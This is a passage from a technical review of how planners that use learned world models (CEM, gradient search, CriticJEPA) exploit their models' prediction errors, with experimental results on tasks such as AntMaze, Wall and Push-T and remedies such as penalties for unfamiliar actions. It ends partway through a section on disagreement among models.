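The third mechanism is best known from the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers, often through changes too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that this doesn't require a complicated network. Take a linear model whose output is the sum of each input coordinate times a weight. If there are *n* coordinates, the average size of a weight is *m*, and the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the best attack changes every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then rises by

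$$\varepsilon\,m\,n$$

When the output has a slope of 0.1 along each of 1,000 input coordinates, changing every coordinate by 0.01 shifts the output by 1. No single coordinate moves noticeably, and each contributes only 0.001 to the shift. With ten coordinates, the shift would be 0.01.

Random changes of the same size are far less effective, because about half of them have the wrong sign. Their total effect on the output has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of only 0.03. The best of 100 sets of random changes would raise the output by about 0.08, and the best of a million by about 0.15.

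Goodfellow and colleagues apply the same rule to deep networks using the sign of the gradient, assuming that the networks are close to linear over short distances. They changed each pixel by 0.25 in MNIST images of handwritten digits, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. One network that misclassified about 1 percent of ordinary test digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the changed ones, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. A network trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified at least 86 percent of the adversarial ones. With photographs, changing pixel values by no more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image file was enough to alter a large network's answer.

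A planner makes the same calculation as an attacker, holding the weights fixed and changing the input along the gradient until the model gives the desired output. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed. This is a broader sense of the term, because the plan need not be close to any good plan. As an illustration, they optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. A planner can find adversarial plans through its ordinary search, without anyone intending to fool the model.

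Plans differ from images in two ways. A tiny change to an image leaves its true label unchanged, so the whole shift in the output is error. But a tiny change to every action in a plan may alter the real outcome, so some of the predicted improvement can be genuine. A plan can also have far fewer coordinates. For the 100 numbers of a 50-action plan in Push-T, the calculation above gives a shift of only 0.1. The danger is greater where the search can change the model's internal states directly, as in the planners that Psenka and colleagues tested, or where it produces a design with thousands of numbers.

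Goodfellow and colleagues note that networks with different designs, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial examples. A model's errors are therefore often more than accidents of one training run. If errors were independent, as the optimizer's curse assumes in its simplest form, comparing the predictions of several networks would expose most overestimates. Errors that the networks share are harder to catch this way.

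### Whether the score gives the errors away

A planner can't always identify and discard overrated plans by their scores. The straight line predicts a reward of 0.87 for an action of 1.4, which is suspicious because no recorded reward exceeds 0.24. But when the cost is the distance to a goal, a good plan should bring it close to zero, so a very low cost doesn't by itself suggest an error.

Tian and colleagues tested how well various scores separate failing plans from successful ones. They took problems that CEM had solved at some point in its search and examined the plans from later rounds, some of which no longer worked. For each score, they measured the probability that it correctly identifies the failing plan in a random pair of one failing and one successful plan, where guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on a task with a wall between two rooms and 0.55 on the cube task.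 The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

Their explanation is that the planner has already optimised the predicted trajectory to look like success. The predicted ending of a failing plan was nearly always as close to the training data as a real image would be. A novelty score computed only from the prediction is therefore low, and nothing in the prediction shows that it won't come true.

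The objection to this premise is that a planner has information besides the score. Scores computed from the actions did slightly better on the wall task, at up to 0.63, because failing plans there contained unusually large actions. The planner can also check whether the planned actions fit the predicted states, or whether several models agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats disagreement between models as a sign that they are extrapolating beyond their data. So the premise holds for the predicted reward and largely for the predicted future, but a planner that uses other information may still detect an error. If the planner includes such a check in the score, however, the search can begin to exploit the check's errors too.

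### Whether gradients are worse than sampling

Every planner that keeps the highest-scoring plan is subject to the optimizer's curse. CEM never computes ∇e, so it has one fewer way than gradient ascent to reach overrated actions. In a simple maze, Agrawal and colleagues found a large gap between model and simulator for gradient planning and almost none for CEM. They suggest that gradient steps may be more likely to move smoothly into latent states outside the training distribution, where the model's errors are large. They also suggest that the search may settle in local minima that exist only in the model.

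The second hypothesis fits narrow ripples like those in the earlier sine example, which trap gradient ascent but hardly affect CEM. Broad errors can also mislead CEM. Suppose CEM searches the straight line from the first example, starting with samples centred on 0.2 and keeping the highest-scoring tenth each round. The line gives larger actions higher scores, so CEM always keeps the largest samples. With many samples, each round moves the centre to the right by about 1.75 times the current spread and reduces the spread to about 0.41 of what it was. The centre stops about three starting spreads to the right of 0.2. If the starting spread is 0.1, CEM ends at 0.5, the best action. If it is 0.4, CEM ends at 1.4, which is exactly as bad as the action reached by the four gradient steps.

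So CEM can exploit an error without differentiating it. In the first case, the narrowing of its samples protected it by limiting how far it could move. Gradient ascent on a straight line has no such limit, and after ten steps it would have reached an action of 3.2, with a true reward of −7.04. An engineer can also limit gradient ascent by stopping early or penalising distance from the starting point.

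Sampling has a more general protection against the model's errors in high dimensions, where random changes rarely line up with a pattern of a thousand small slopes. If those slopes belonged to the true reward, CEM would miss most of that gain too, so a weak search exploits the model less partly because it finds fewer improvements of any kind, including real ones.

Tian and colleagues showed that longer searches with CEM or model predictive path integral control can also replace working plans with failing ones that have a lower predicted cost. Gradient search is in principle more vulnerable to the model's errors, because ∇e steers it in addition to the effect of selection. Whether it does worse on a particular task depends on the shape of the errors and on how far each search moves.

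### When exploitation stays mild

The premises can all be true without much harm following. One way is for the errors to be small wherever the search goes. If *i* is the action with the highest predicted reward and *j* the best action within reach, then r̂_i ≥ r̂_j, and rearranging gives

$$r_j - r_i \;\le\; e_i - e_j$$

The loss from trusting the model can't exceed the difference between its largest and smallest errors. Liu and colleagues use this bound for choosing from a fixed set of plans. For the straight line, the bound is 0.04 over the recorded range and 1.44 if the search may go up to 1.4. A gradient search may stop at a lower peak than *i*, but if it ends with a higher predicted reward than it started with, the true reward can't have fallen by more than this bound.

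Large errors can be harmless if they change slowly from one action to the next. Suppose the slope of the optimism never exceeds *g*, and the true reward is concave, with a downward curvature of at least κ in every direction. Where the gradient search settles, the slope of the true reward is also at most *g*, so the true reward there is within g²/(2κ) of its maximum. For the reward a − a², κ = 2. If g = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.0025, even if the model overrates every action by 100. The line's error does not change slowly, since the slope of its optimism is already 0.6 at the best action and keeps growing.

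A search may also fail to reach the model's errors if the actions are narrowly limited, it starts close to recorded behaviour or it takes few steps. If the model scores unfamiliar actions too low, ∇e points back towards the data, so the search may miss a better action but won't move towards one that only appears better.

Some planners seem to work under such conditions. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and in six of them the final plan failed on at most 8 percent of the problems that the search had solved along the way. Spieler and Behnke found only small differences between the predicted and actual returns of their gradient planner on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright. They suggest that the short horizon of three steps kept the predictions accurate, and that replanning at every step may have compensated for the remaining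 errors. They measured this on only one task and acknowledge that the model may be less accurate on others.

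## Experiments that executed the plan as the search went on

A planner normally executes only its final plan, so a failure doesn't show whether the search found a better plan earlier. In a simulator, researchers can also execute the intermediate plans, each from the same state, and compare the outcomes with the model's predictions. Liu and colleagues did this for a gradient-based planner, and Tian and colleagues did it for sampling-based planners.

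### Ninety gradient steps in a maze

In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a place shown in an image. Liu and colleagues began with an existing planner, H-JEPA, which uses world models at three levels. The upper two levels plan in long time steps and each set a subgoal for the level below, while the lowest chooses the joint movements. Each level starts from random candidate plans and takes up to 90 gradient steps to bring the predicted states closer to its goal.

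At 720 moments when the robot was due to replan, Liu and colleagues saved the full state of the simulator. They executed the plan as it stood after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps, resetting the simulator each time. The true error was the squared distance in latent space between the state the robot reached and the subgoal. It fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, but was still 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Optimism, the true error minus the predicted error, rose from 8.6 to 16.7 over the whole search. The predicted error therefore fell by 10.0, although the true error fell by only 1.9.

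These errors are measured after the few actions (usually ten) the robot executes before replanning, while the planner optimises the whole plan. A plan that starts with a detour would score badly on this measure, which could explain part of the stall in the true error. Such detours can't explain the growth in optimism, because optimism compares the prediction and the outcome at the same moment.

The search was also unreliable. Liu and colleagues ran the planner three times on the same 50 tasks, changing only the random starting candidates. The runs solved 68, 80 and 68 percent of the tasks, but 46 of the 50 tasks were solved at least once. So the model was good enough to plan a route in nearly every task, but a typical run failed on about a fifth of the tasks that were solved at least once. Giving the bottom level five times as many starting candidates did not help; three more runs solved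 an average of 70 percent.

### Ranking plans and guiding a search

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the same model could at least tell good plans from bad ones. At 300 saved states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the model's ranking of each set with the true ranking. The first set came from eight separate gradient searches, each with 100 starting candidates. The second consisted of recorded action sequences that had begun in similar states, and the third came from a network trained to propose actions for a given goal. A random choice among eight plans would find the best one 12.5 percent of the time.

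| Source of the plans | Rank correlation | Best plan chosen | True error of the chosen plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model's weights were the same in all three rows, but its ranking was informative for recorded and proposed plans and useless for plans found by its own search. Ranking given plans is easier for a model than guiding a search because, as explained above, it only requires the errors on those plans to be similar. Suppose three plans have true costs of 20, 25 and 30, and the model underestimates each by somewhere between 6 and 10. The errors are large, but they differ by at most 4 while the true costs differ by at least 5, so the order can't change.

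A gradient search follows the slope of the model's error as well as that of the true cost, so after 90 steps the plan has drifted towards places where the model underestimates the cost. The planner then keeps the best-scoring of 100 such plans. All eight plans selected this way have low predicted costs, and much of the remaining difference between those costs is model error.

The correlation could also be near zero because the eight searches ended with about equally good plans, which would leave little true difference to rank. But that would not explain the optimism of 17.4, which doesn't depend on how the plans rank.

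A planner needs candidate actions that lead toward the goal and that the model can rank accurately. The model ranked the recorded actions more accurately than the other candidates, but the plan it chose from them had the highest true error, because those actions lead wherever the robot happened to go when they were recorded.

### CriticJEPA

Liu and colleagues built their planner, CriticJEPA, on this division of labour. A separate network at each level proposes plans, and the frozen world model chooses among them. (The "critic" in the name is the world model, not a network that predicts total future reward.)

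The proposal network learns from recordings without any rewards. Each recorded action segment led from one state to another, so it serves as an example of how to reach the second state from the first. The network learns to turn random noise into such segments, a technique called flow matching. Let x₁ be a recorded segment, x₀ random noise of the same size, and x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁ a mixture of the two, with τ between 0 and 1. The context *c* contains the starting state, the displacement to the goal and the length of the plan. The network *v* minimises

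$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(x_\tau,\tau,c)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2$$

so it learns the direction that leads from noise to a plausible segment. To propose a plan, the computer draws fresh noise and follows *v* for four steps. Different noise gives a different plan for the same goal.

In the simplest version, CriticJEPA-0, the world model predicts the outcome of every proposal and the planner keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost *C*. CriticJEPA-5 first improves every proposal with five gradient steps on

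$$C(a)+\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2$$

where a_prop is the original proposal, *d* is the number of entries in the plan and λ is 0.1. The second term penalises moving away from the proposal. The planner then makes its final choice by *C* alone.

The table gives success rates in percent. "One proposal" means executing a single proposal without using the world model. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. FourRoom is a navigation task with narrow doorways.

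| Task | H-JEPA gradient search | One proposal | CriticJEPA-0 | CriticJEPA-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 67.6 | 44.7 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| Push-T, two levels | 43.3 | 34.7 | 52.0 | 57.3 |
| Push-T, three levels | 9.3 | 18.0 | 18.7 | 22.7 |
| Cube, two levels | 49.3 | 100 | 100 | 92.0 |
| Cube, three levels | 48.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FourRoom | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

AntMaze supports the idea best. A single proposal did worse there than gradient search, but using the model to choose among many proposals did better than gradient search, so the model helped a lot. On Cube and FourRoom, a single proposal already solved every episode, so the world model could not improve the result. Gradient search failed on half of the Cube episodes that a network trained on recorded behaviour solved without planning. On two-level Cube, CriticJEPA-5 did worse than one proposal. The gradient steps may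 be the cause, although this version also chose from a smaller pool of proposals.

A few gradient steps helped on AntMaze. For one model with a fixed number of proposals, success rose from 84.0 percent with no steps to 94.7 percent with two, and was 91.3 percent with 10 and 90.7 percent with 20. Each figure comes from 150 episodes, so the gain from the first two steps is fairly clear, but the decline afterwards could be due to chance.

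CriticJEPA-5 used about 5 trillion arithmetic operations per AntMaze episode, compared with 131 trillion for the original planner. This count excludes training the proposal networks. The method depends on recordings that contain useful pieces of behaviour, since the proposals imitate them.

### Working plans that a longer search loses

Tian and colleagues ran a similar test on CEM. They used publicly released world models that predict latent states from images, including DINO-WM and LeWM (LeWorldModel). In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. CEM sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and refitted its distribution to the best 30. After each round, Tian and colleagues executed the plan at the centre of the distribution, always from the original starting state.

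On Wall with DINO-WM, the share of plans that reached the goal rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30. In a longer run, it was 0.28 after 60 rounds. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, but the cost that the simulator measured for the same plans began to rise after round 11. The decline was much smaller on two tasks with LeWM, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, which also has a door between two rooms. Boney and colleagues described a similar case in 2019, with a model of simulator states instead of images.

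Tian and colleagues summarise such losses in an adversarial rate. They count the problems that the plan from at least one round solved, then take the fraction of those that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but its final plans failed on 64 of those, a rate of 52 percent. Stopping every search at round 11 would have saved only about 25 of the 64, because different problems were solved at different times.

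In every case where Tian and colleagues could compare a working plan with the failing plan that replaced it, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan. This lower predicted cost is why CEM replaced the working plans, so the adversarial rate was not just the result of borderline plans moving in and out of the goal region by chance from round to round.

Tian and colleagues also found seven combinations of world model, task and planner that lost between 14 and 68 percent of their solved problems, whereas the six reported above lost few. The seven include both CEM and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), and all three world models tested.

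The obvious precautions did little. Limiting every action to its recorded range lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 37 percent and raised success to 0.52. On TwoRoom, the same limit lowered the adversarial rate from 7 to 1 percent but also lowered success from 0.77 to 0.70, so a low adversarial rate doesn't by itself mean that a planner works well. Novelty scores, as reported above, identified the failing plans barely better than chance.

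### Mislabelled positions on Wall

In the Wall recordings, the agent moves twice as far in the images as in the stored positions, and this mismatch explains most of the failures there. The model predicted only half the true change in position for each action, and CEM's failing plans used actions that were too large. Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the released model further on them. With the same CEM search, success rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell to 5 percent. On a subset of 50 problems, success was 0.84 after further training on the corrected positions but only 0.42 after further training on the original ones, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training.

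The Wall result is therefore weak evidence of how often a sampling planner goes wrong in general, and the other losses need another explanation. LeWM lost 47 percent of its solved problems on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, and Tian and colleagues found no comparable fault in the Reacher data.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also devised a repair they call the round-trip check. Unlike correcting the data, it doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the data. A second, much smaller network takes two successive states predicted by the world model and estimates which action would lead from the first to the second. If the estimate differs from the planned action, that action is inconsistent with the predicted states.

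The models in these tests predict one state for every block of five actions, and the two states at the ends of a block don't reveal all five. An agent that goes right and then up can end at the same point as one that goes up and then right. The states may still reveal the sum of the actions. On TwoRoom, a network given both states explained 96 percent of the variation in this sum, but predicted the individual actions no better than their average would. The check therefore compares only the sums. For a plan of *H* blocks with predicted states ŝ_t, the mismatch is

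$$r(a)=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g(\hat s_t,\hat s_{t+1})-\mathrm{sum}(a_t)\big\|^2$$

where *g* is the small network and a_t is the *t*-th block of actions. CEM then minimises

$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a)$$

where ĉ is the ordinary predicted cost. The standard deviations σ over the current candidates put the two terms on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the actions of a block add up to 10 units to the right but the predicted states look 6 units apart, the block has a mismatch of 16. For a working plan it should be close to zero. A failing plan drops below a working one when its extra penalty outweighs its advantage in predicted cost.

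The table shows all thirteen combinations, without replanning. JEPA-WM is the third world model. In PointMaze, a point moves through a simple maze.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
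| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
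| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, and five of the gains were statistically significant. On Wall with DINO-WM, it nearly doubled CEM's success rate and cut the adversarial rate to 10 percent. Tripling the number of samples without the check gave a success rate of only 45 percent, and penalizing disagreement among five predictors gave 61 percent. On Cube, CEM alone solved 76 percent of the problems in at least one round, but with the check its final plans solved 79 percent, so the check does more than preserve plans that CEM would otherwise lose.

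The extra network adds little computation. Training it took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and planning time rose by 0.2 and 3.1 percent. The larger drawback is that success fell for five of the six planners that had little wrong with them (the lower part of the table). Some of these drops could be due to chance, but Tian and colleagues recommend leaving such planners unchanged. To identify them, they suggest executing every intermediate plan on about 50 separate problems. With 30 rounds, that means 1,500 executions from exactly reproduced starting states, which is easy in a simulator but laborious with a real robot.

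The check works only where the sum of the actions determines the movement. This may be why it helped so little on Reacher, where the actions are torques and their effect depends on how the arm is already moving. The check can also miss a wrong prediction that is consistent with the actions. For example, if a model predicted that the agent would pass through a solid wall at its normal speed, the actions inferred from the predicted states would match the planned ones.

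A search can also exploit errors in the check. On Wall, doubling the search to 60 rounds lowered success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65. This did not happen on Cube or TwoRoom, but the Wall result suggests that a long enough search can find plans that exploit errors in both networks.

Frequent replanning can make the check unnecessary. The usual procedure for Wall stops each search after ten rounds, just before CEM's plans get worse, and the agent then plans again from the state it has reached. After two plans, success was 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it. On Cube, where replanning helped less, the check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81.

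### Whether sampling planners are immune

These losses are consistent with the tiny gap between model and simulator that Agrawal and colleagues reported for CEM. They measured that gap on 50 PointMaze trajectories with DINO-WM. When Tian and colleagues tested CEM on the same task with the same kind of model, it solved all 50 problems and lost none. But CEM with DINO-WM lost half of its solved problems on Wall, so sampling doesn't always protect a planner.

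Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Skill-JEPA* that CEM's first candidates can be outside the training distribution, even before any refinement. For a walking robot, these candidates are random, unrelated commands to all the joints, whereas the training recordings contain coordinated steps. On four simulated tasks, the model's prediction errors were several times larger for CEM's first candidates than for recorded actions.

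Couso Coddou and colleagues then let CEM sample from a learned set of short movements, so that its first candidates looked more like the data. On the Two-Rooms task (the same environment as TwoRoom) with goals 80 steps away, sampling once and executing the best candidate succeeded in 94 percent of trials. Refining the search over the same movements with CEM lowered this to 69 percent, although the model was fairly accurate where the search began. This fits the pattern on Wall, but the researchers did not execute the intermediate plans, so something other than prediction errors could be the cause.

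How much a sampling planner loses therefore depends on the model and the task, and PointMaze happens to be a favourable case.

### Failures of search

A plan can fail even when the search hasn't exploited the model's errors. The planner may never have tried a plan that the model would have ranked first, which is the first kind of failure that Cai and colleagues described. To distinguish the two, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, took tasks with a known solution, such as a recorded sequence of actions whose final image became the goal, and scored that solution with the planner's own predicted cost. They called the failure a search failure if the known solution scored better than every candidate they had recorded from CEM, and a scoring failure if CEM had tried something that scored at least as well.

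The proportion of failures that were search failures depended strongly on the task. On Push-T, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, there were no search failures among the 67 failures with DINO-WM or the 85 with JEPA-WM. There were also none among the 25 failures of two models that were trained on recordings of real robots and tested in a simulated kitchen.

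Jia and colleagues also examined the 68 Metaworld tasks where CEM's best-scoring candidate failed with DINO-WM. The cost of the real outcome was always higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3. The cost would have ranked a successful plan above a failing one in 94 percent of random pairs if computed from real outcomes, but it did so in only 54 percent when computed from predicted ones. The errors were therefore in the model's predictions, not in the goal distance used as the cost.

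More searching should help with search failures but do little for scoring failures. When Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many samples, successes on Push-T rose from 62 to 70 of 96 tasks with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with each model. But successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM, and the rise from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM could be due to chance.

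The kind of failure depends on the model's accuracy as well as the task. Jia and colleagues degraded DINO-WM on Push-T by storing its weights at lower precision. The share of scoring failures rose from 22 percent at full precision to 80 percent at six bits and 100 percent at three. When the model is accurate, the planner's main difficulty is finding good plans, but a less accurate model leads it to choose bad ones.

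This agrees with Tian and colleagues' results on Push-T, where planners lost few of the problems they had solved. The two studies seem to disagree about Wall. Jia and colleagues classed 19 of 25 failures with DINO-WM as search failures, because a scripted path through the door had a lower predicted cost than any plan in CEM's final round. Tian and colleagues attribute losses on the same task to the search selecting failing plans over successful ones.

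Both can be right about the same problem. Suppose the predicted cost is 0.1 for the scripted path, 0.4 for the failing plan that CEM returns, and 0.6 for a plan that worked in an earlier round but ended a little way from the goal. The failing plan counts as a search failure because CEM missed the scripted path, which has a lower predicted cost. It also counts as adversarial because the model scored it better than the plan that worked, so CEM gave up the working plan for it.

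In Tian and colleagues' experiments on Wall, tripling the samples didn't significantly improve success and doubling the rounds reduced it, whereas correcting the data more than doubled it with the same search. Jia and colleagues, however, raised CEM's successes from 39 to 59 of 64 without changing the model, by including recorded movements among the first samples. A search that starts near a good plan can avoid plans that the model overrates, while a longer search from a random start tends to run into them. "Search failure" therefore describes most of the Wall failures accurately, but it is misleading if it suggests that the only remedy is more searching. Jia and colleagues themselves warn that the label doesn't guarantee that a larger search will succeed.

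### Goal distances that mislead

A planner can also fail when its predictions are right and its search is thorough, because its cost function is a bad measure of progress. All the planners above compare latent states, and the distance between two latent states need not match the distance the agent has to travel. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, compared the two distances in a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. Latent distance rose clearly with true distance for positions less than 20 units apart, hardly rose beyond about 80 units, and fell beyond about 120. An agent far from its goal could therefore lower its cost by moving further away.

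The encoder had kept the agent's position, which a simple linear formula could recover almost perfectly from the latent state. Singh replaced latent distance with the distance between these recovered positions and left the world model unchanged. For goals that lay 100 steps ahead in the recordings, CEM's success rate rose from 26 to 88 percent.

Singh also trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two recorded images. This second replacement raised success further, to 98 percent, even though its estimates followed straight-line distance less closely than the recovered positions did. For pairs of positions the same distance apart, the network's estimate was 24 percent higher when the dividing wall lay between them, while latent distance was 4 percent lower. The agent has to go round by the door, so the number of steps measures progress better than straight-line distance does.

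This is a wrongly specified reward, not model exploitation, and it can't account for the main results above. Liu and Tian and their colleagues used the same latent distance for the predicted and the executed outcome, so a fault in the distance would affect both and would not make the predicted cost fall while the executed cost rose. A faulty distance might, however, explain why refinement did so badly on Two-Rooms in *Skill-JEPA*, since searching a misleading cost more thoroughly can take the agent further from a distant goal.

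Singh also argues that the predictor did not limit performance, because its error 75 steps ahead was only 19 percent of the error from assuming that nothing moves. That test used recorded actions, so it provides little evidence about the predictor's accuracy on actions that a search would choose. The 98 percent success rate is stronger evidence, because CEM still chose the actions using the same model. All of these results come from one simple environment, with 50 episodes per comparison and a single training run for each model.

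Changing the cost can also give the search a new error to exploit. With the world model released by LeWorldModel's original developers, a cost based on recovered positions raised success from 14 to 70 percent, but one based on the learned step estimate reached only 34 percent. That model's predictions were less accurate, and a step network trained on real images had a 74 percent larger error when it received predicted states. Training the network on predicted states as well reduced the increase to 11 percent, and the 34 percent success rate was measured after this change.

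## Restricting the search to actions the model can judge

A planner that exploits its model can keep the model and change the objective instead. The usual way is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\max_a\;\hat r(a)-\lambda\,u(a)$$

The penalty *u* should be large for actions that the model is likely to misjudge, and λ sets how much predicted reward offsets one unit of penalty. CriticJEPA's anchor to the proposed plan and the round-trip check both have this form. Most other penalties measure either distance from the recorded data or disagreement among several models.

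### Choosing the weight

With the penalty, the search follows the gradient

$$\nabla\hat r-\lambda\nabla u=\nabla r+(\nabla e-\lambda\nabla u)$$

where *e* is the optimism. The ideal penalty has a slope that cancels the slope of the optimism. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to the reward a − a², this is possible. The line's optimism is (a − 0.2)² − 0.013, where 0.2 is the middle of the recorded range. If *u* is the squared distance from 0.2, a weight of 1 removes everything but a constant. The table shows where the search ends with other weights.

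| λ | Action chosen | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.95 | −7.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The search still exploits the model with a weight of 0.1, but with a weight of 10 it hardly moves from its starting action of 0.2, which had a true reward of 0.16. Engineers usually have to execute plans to find the best weight, because the predicted rewards don't show which one it is.

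A penalty that is too large does less damage than one that is too small. Suppose λu(a) is at least as large as the optimism for every action within reach. The penalised score is then never higher than the true reward. If *i* is the action with the highest penalised score and *j* the best action, it follows that

$$r_j-r_i\;\le\;\lambda u_j-e_j$$

The loss depends only on how far the penalty exceeds the optimism at the best action. The model's errors on other actions, however large, can't lead the search to them. But this guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the optimism at every action, and no practical penalty is known to meet that condition.

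### Staying near the recorded data

A model is more likely to be wrong about unfamiliar actions, so it is natural to penalize actions that have low probability under the training distribution. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) estimated the slope of this probability without estimating the probability itself. They added Gaussian noise to recorded states and actions and trained a network *g*, called a denoising autoencoder, to recover the originals.

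The best guess at the original is usually closer to the bulk of the data than the noisy version is. For example, suppose the recorded values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the noisy value is 2, the best guess is 1.6. The correction of −0.4 points back towards the data. In general, for a noise level σ, the best possible denoiser satisfies

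$$g(x)-x=\sigma^2\,\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x)$$

where p_σ is the density of the data after adding noise. The planner can therefore give the denoiser a short stretch of its own plan, and the correction shows how to make that stretch more like the recordings. Adding a multiple of this correction to the gradient of the predicted reward pulls the plan towards familiar behaviour. Boney and colleagues found that simply subtracting α‖g(x) − x‖² from the predicted reward worked as well, with α in the role of λ.

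This simpler penalty can miss unfamiliar paths, because the correction is zero wherever the density is flat. Suppose half the recorded paths pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. By symmetry, the denoiser makes no correction to a path straight down the middle, so the penalty there is zero even though no recorded path goes that way. *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Boney, Kannala and Ilin, 2019) instead trains a network to output an energy, which is high where data are rare and whose gradient gives the denoising correction.

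Boney and colleagues first tested the denoiser on a simulated chemical reactor controlled by three valves. The planner had to raise the output from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below a shutdown limit. They trained the model on about half a million steps of operation by conventional controllers, and optimised a 30-hour plan with 10,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Without the penalty, the plan moved the valves abruptly, the real process departed from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit. With the penalty, the real process stayed close to the prediction, and the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much sooner than under the conventional controllers. The search can therefore exploit a model's errors even with only three controls and plenty of training data.

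The second test compared planners on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. With a model trained on only five episodes, the gradient planner found plans whose predicted rewards were far higher than the rewards they earned. CEM had the same problem, though less severely, and the penalty helped both. On a cart-pole task with one action component, there was little exploitation and the penalty made no noticeable difference.

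Boney and colleagues then used models trained for 300 episodes and replanned at every step. CEM had an average return of 10,955 without the denoiser's penalty and 12,967 with it, a difference smaller than the standard deviations of about 3,000. Adam failed completely without the penalty because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states, but it reached 12,796 with the penalty, a clear improvement. The models were ensembles, so averaging over several networks had not been enough to prevent Adam's failure. The energy-based penalty gave CEM a return of 13,052, too close to the denoiser's result to favour either penalty.

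Penalising unfamiliar behaviour also discourages exploration that would produce better data during learning. When Boney and colleagues trained new models while the robot was acting, the penalised planners learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten. They never reached the return that the unpenalised CEM planner achieved with longer training. Adding random noise to the planned actions improved the penalised planners' final result.

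The weight was also hard to transfer between tasks, ranging from 0.001 on cart-pole to 2 on half-cheetah. The denoiser can be wrong too. Boney and colleagues argue that a planner won't exploit its errors, because the denoiser estimates the slope of the density directly. But they trained it only on recordings with a moderate amount of noise, so its corrections far from the data are also extrapolations.

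Familiarity is also an imperfect measure of the model's accuracy. In the straight-line example, the best action is outside the recorded range. In the Wall task, the recordings contained the wrong positions, so a plan could closely resemble them and still fail.

Byravan and colleagues used a related method because their policy tended to exploit the model. They penalised the policy when its distribution of actions differed from a fixed bell-shaped distribution, measuring the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalty discourages extreme actions, but not unfamiliar combinations of states and actions, because the fixed distribution doesn't come from the recordings.

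### Disagreement among models

A planner can penalize an action according to how poorly the data determine its outcome, rather than how unfamiliar the action is. To estimate this, engineers train several networks on the same recordings, starting from different random weights. The networks' predictions should be similar where there are many recordings, but nothing in particular keeps them similar elsewhere. The planner can therefore use the spread of the predictions as the penalty.

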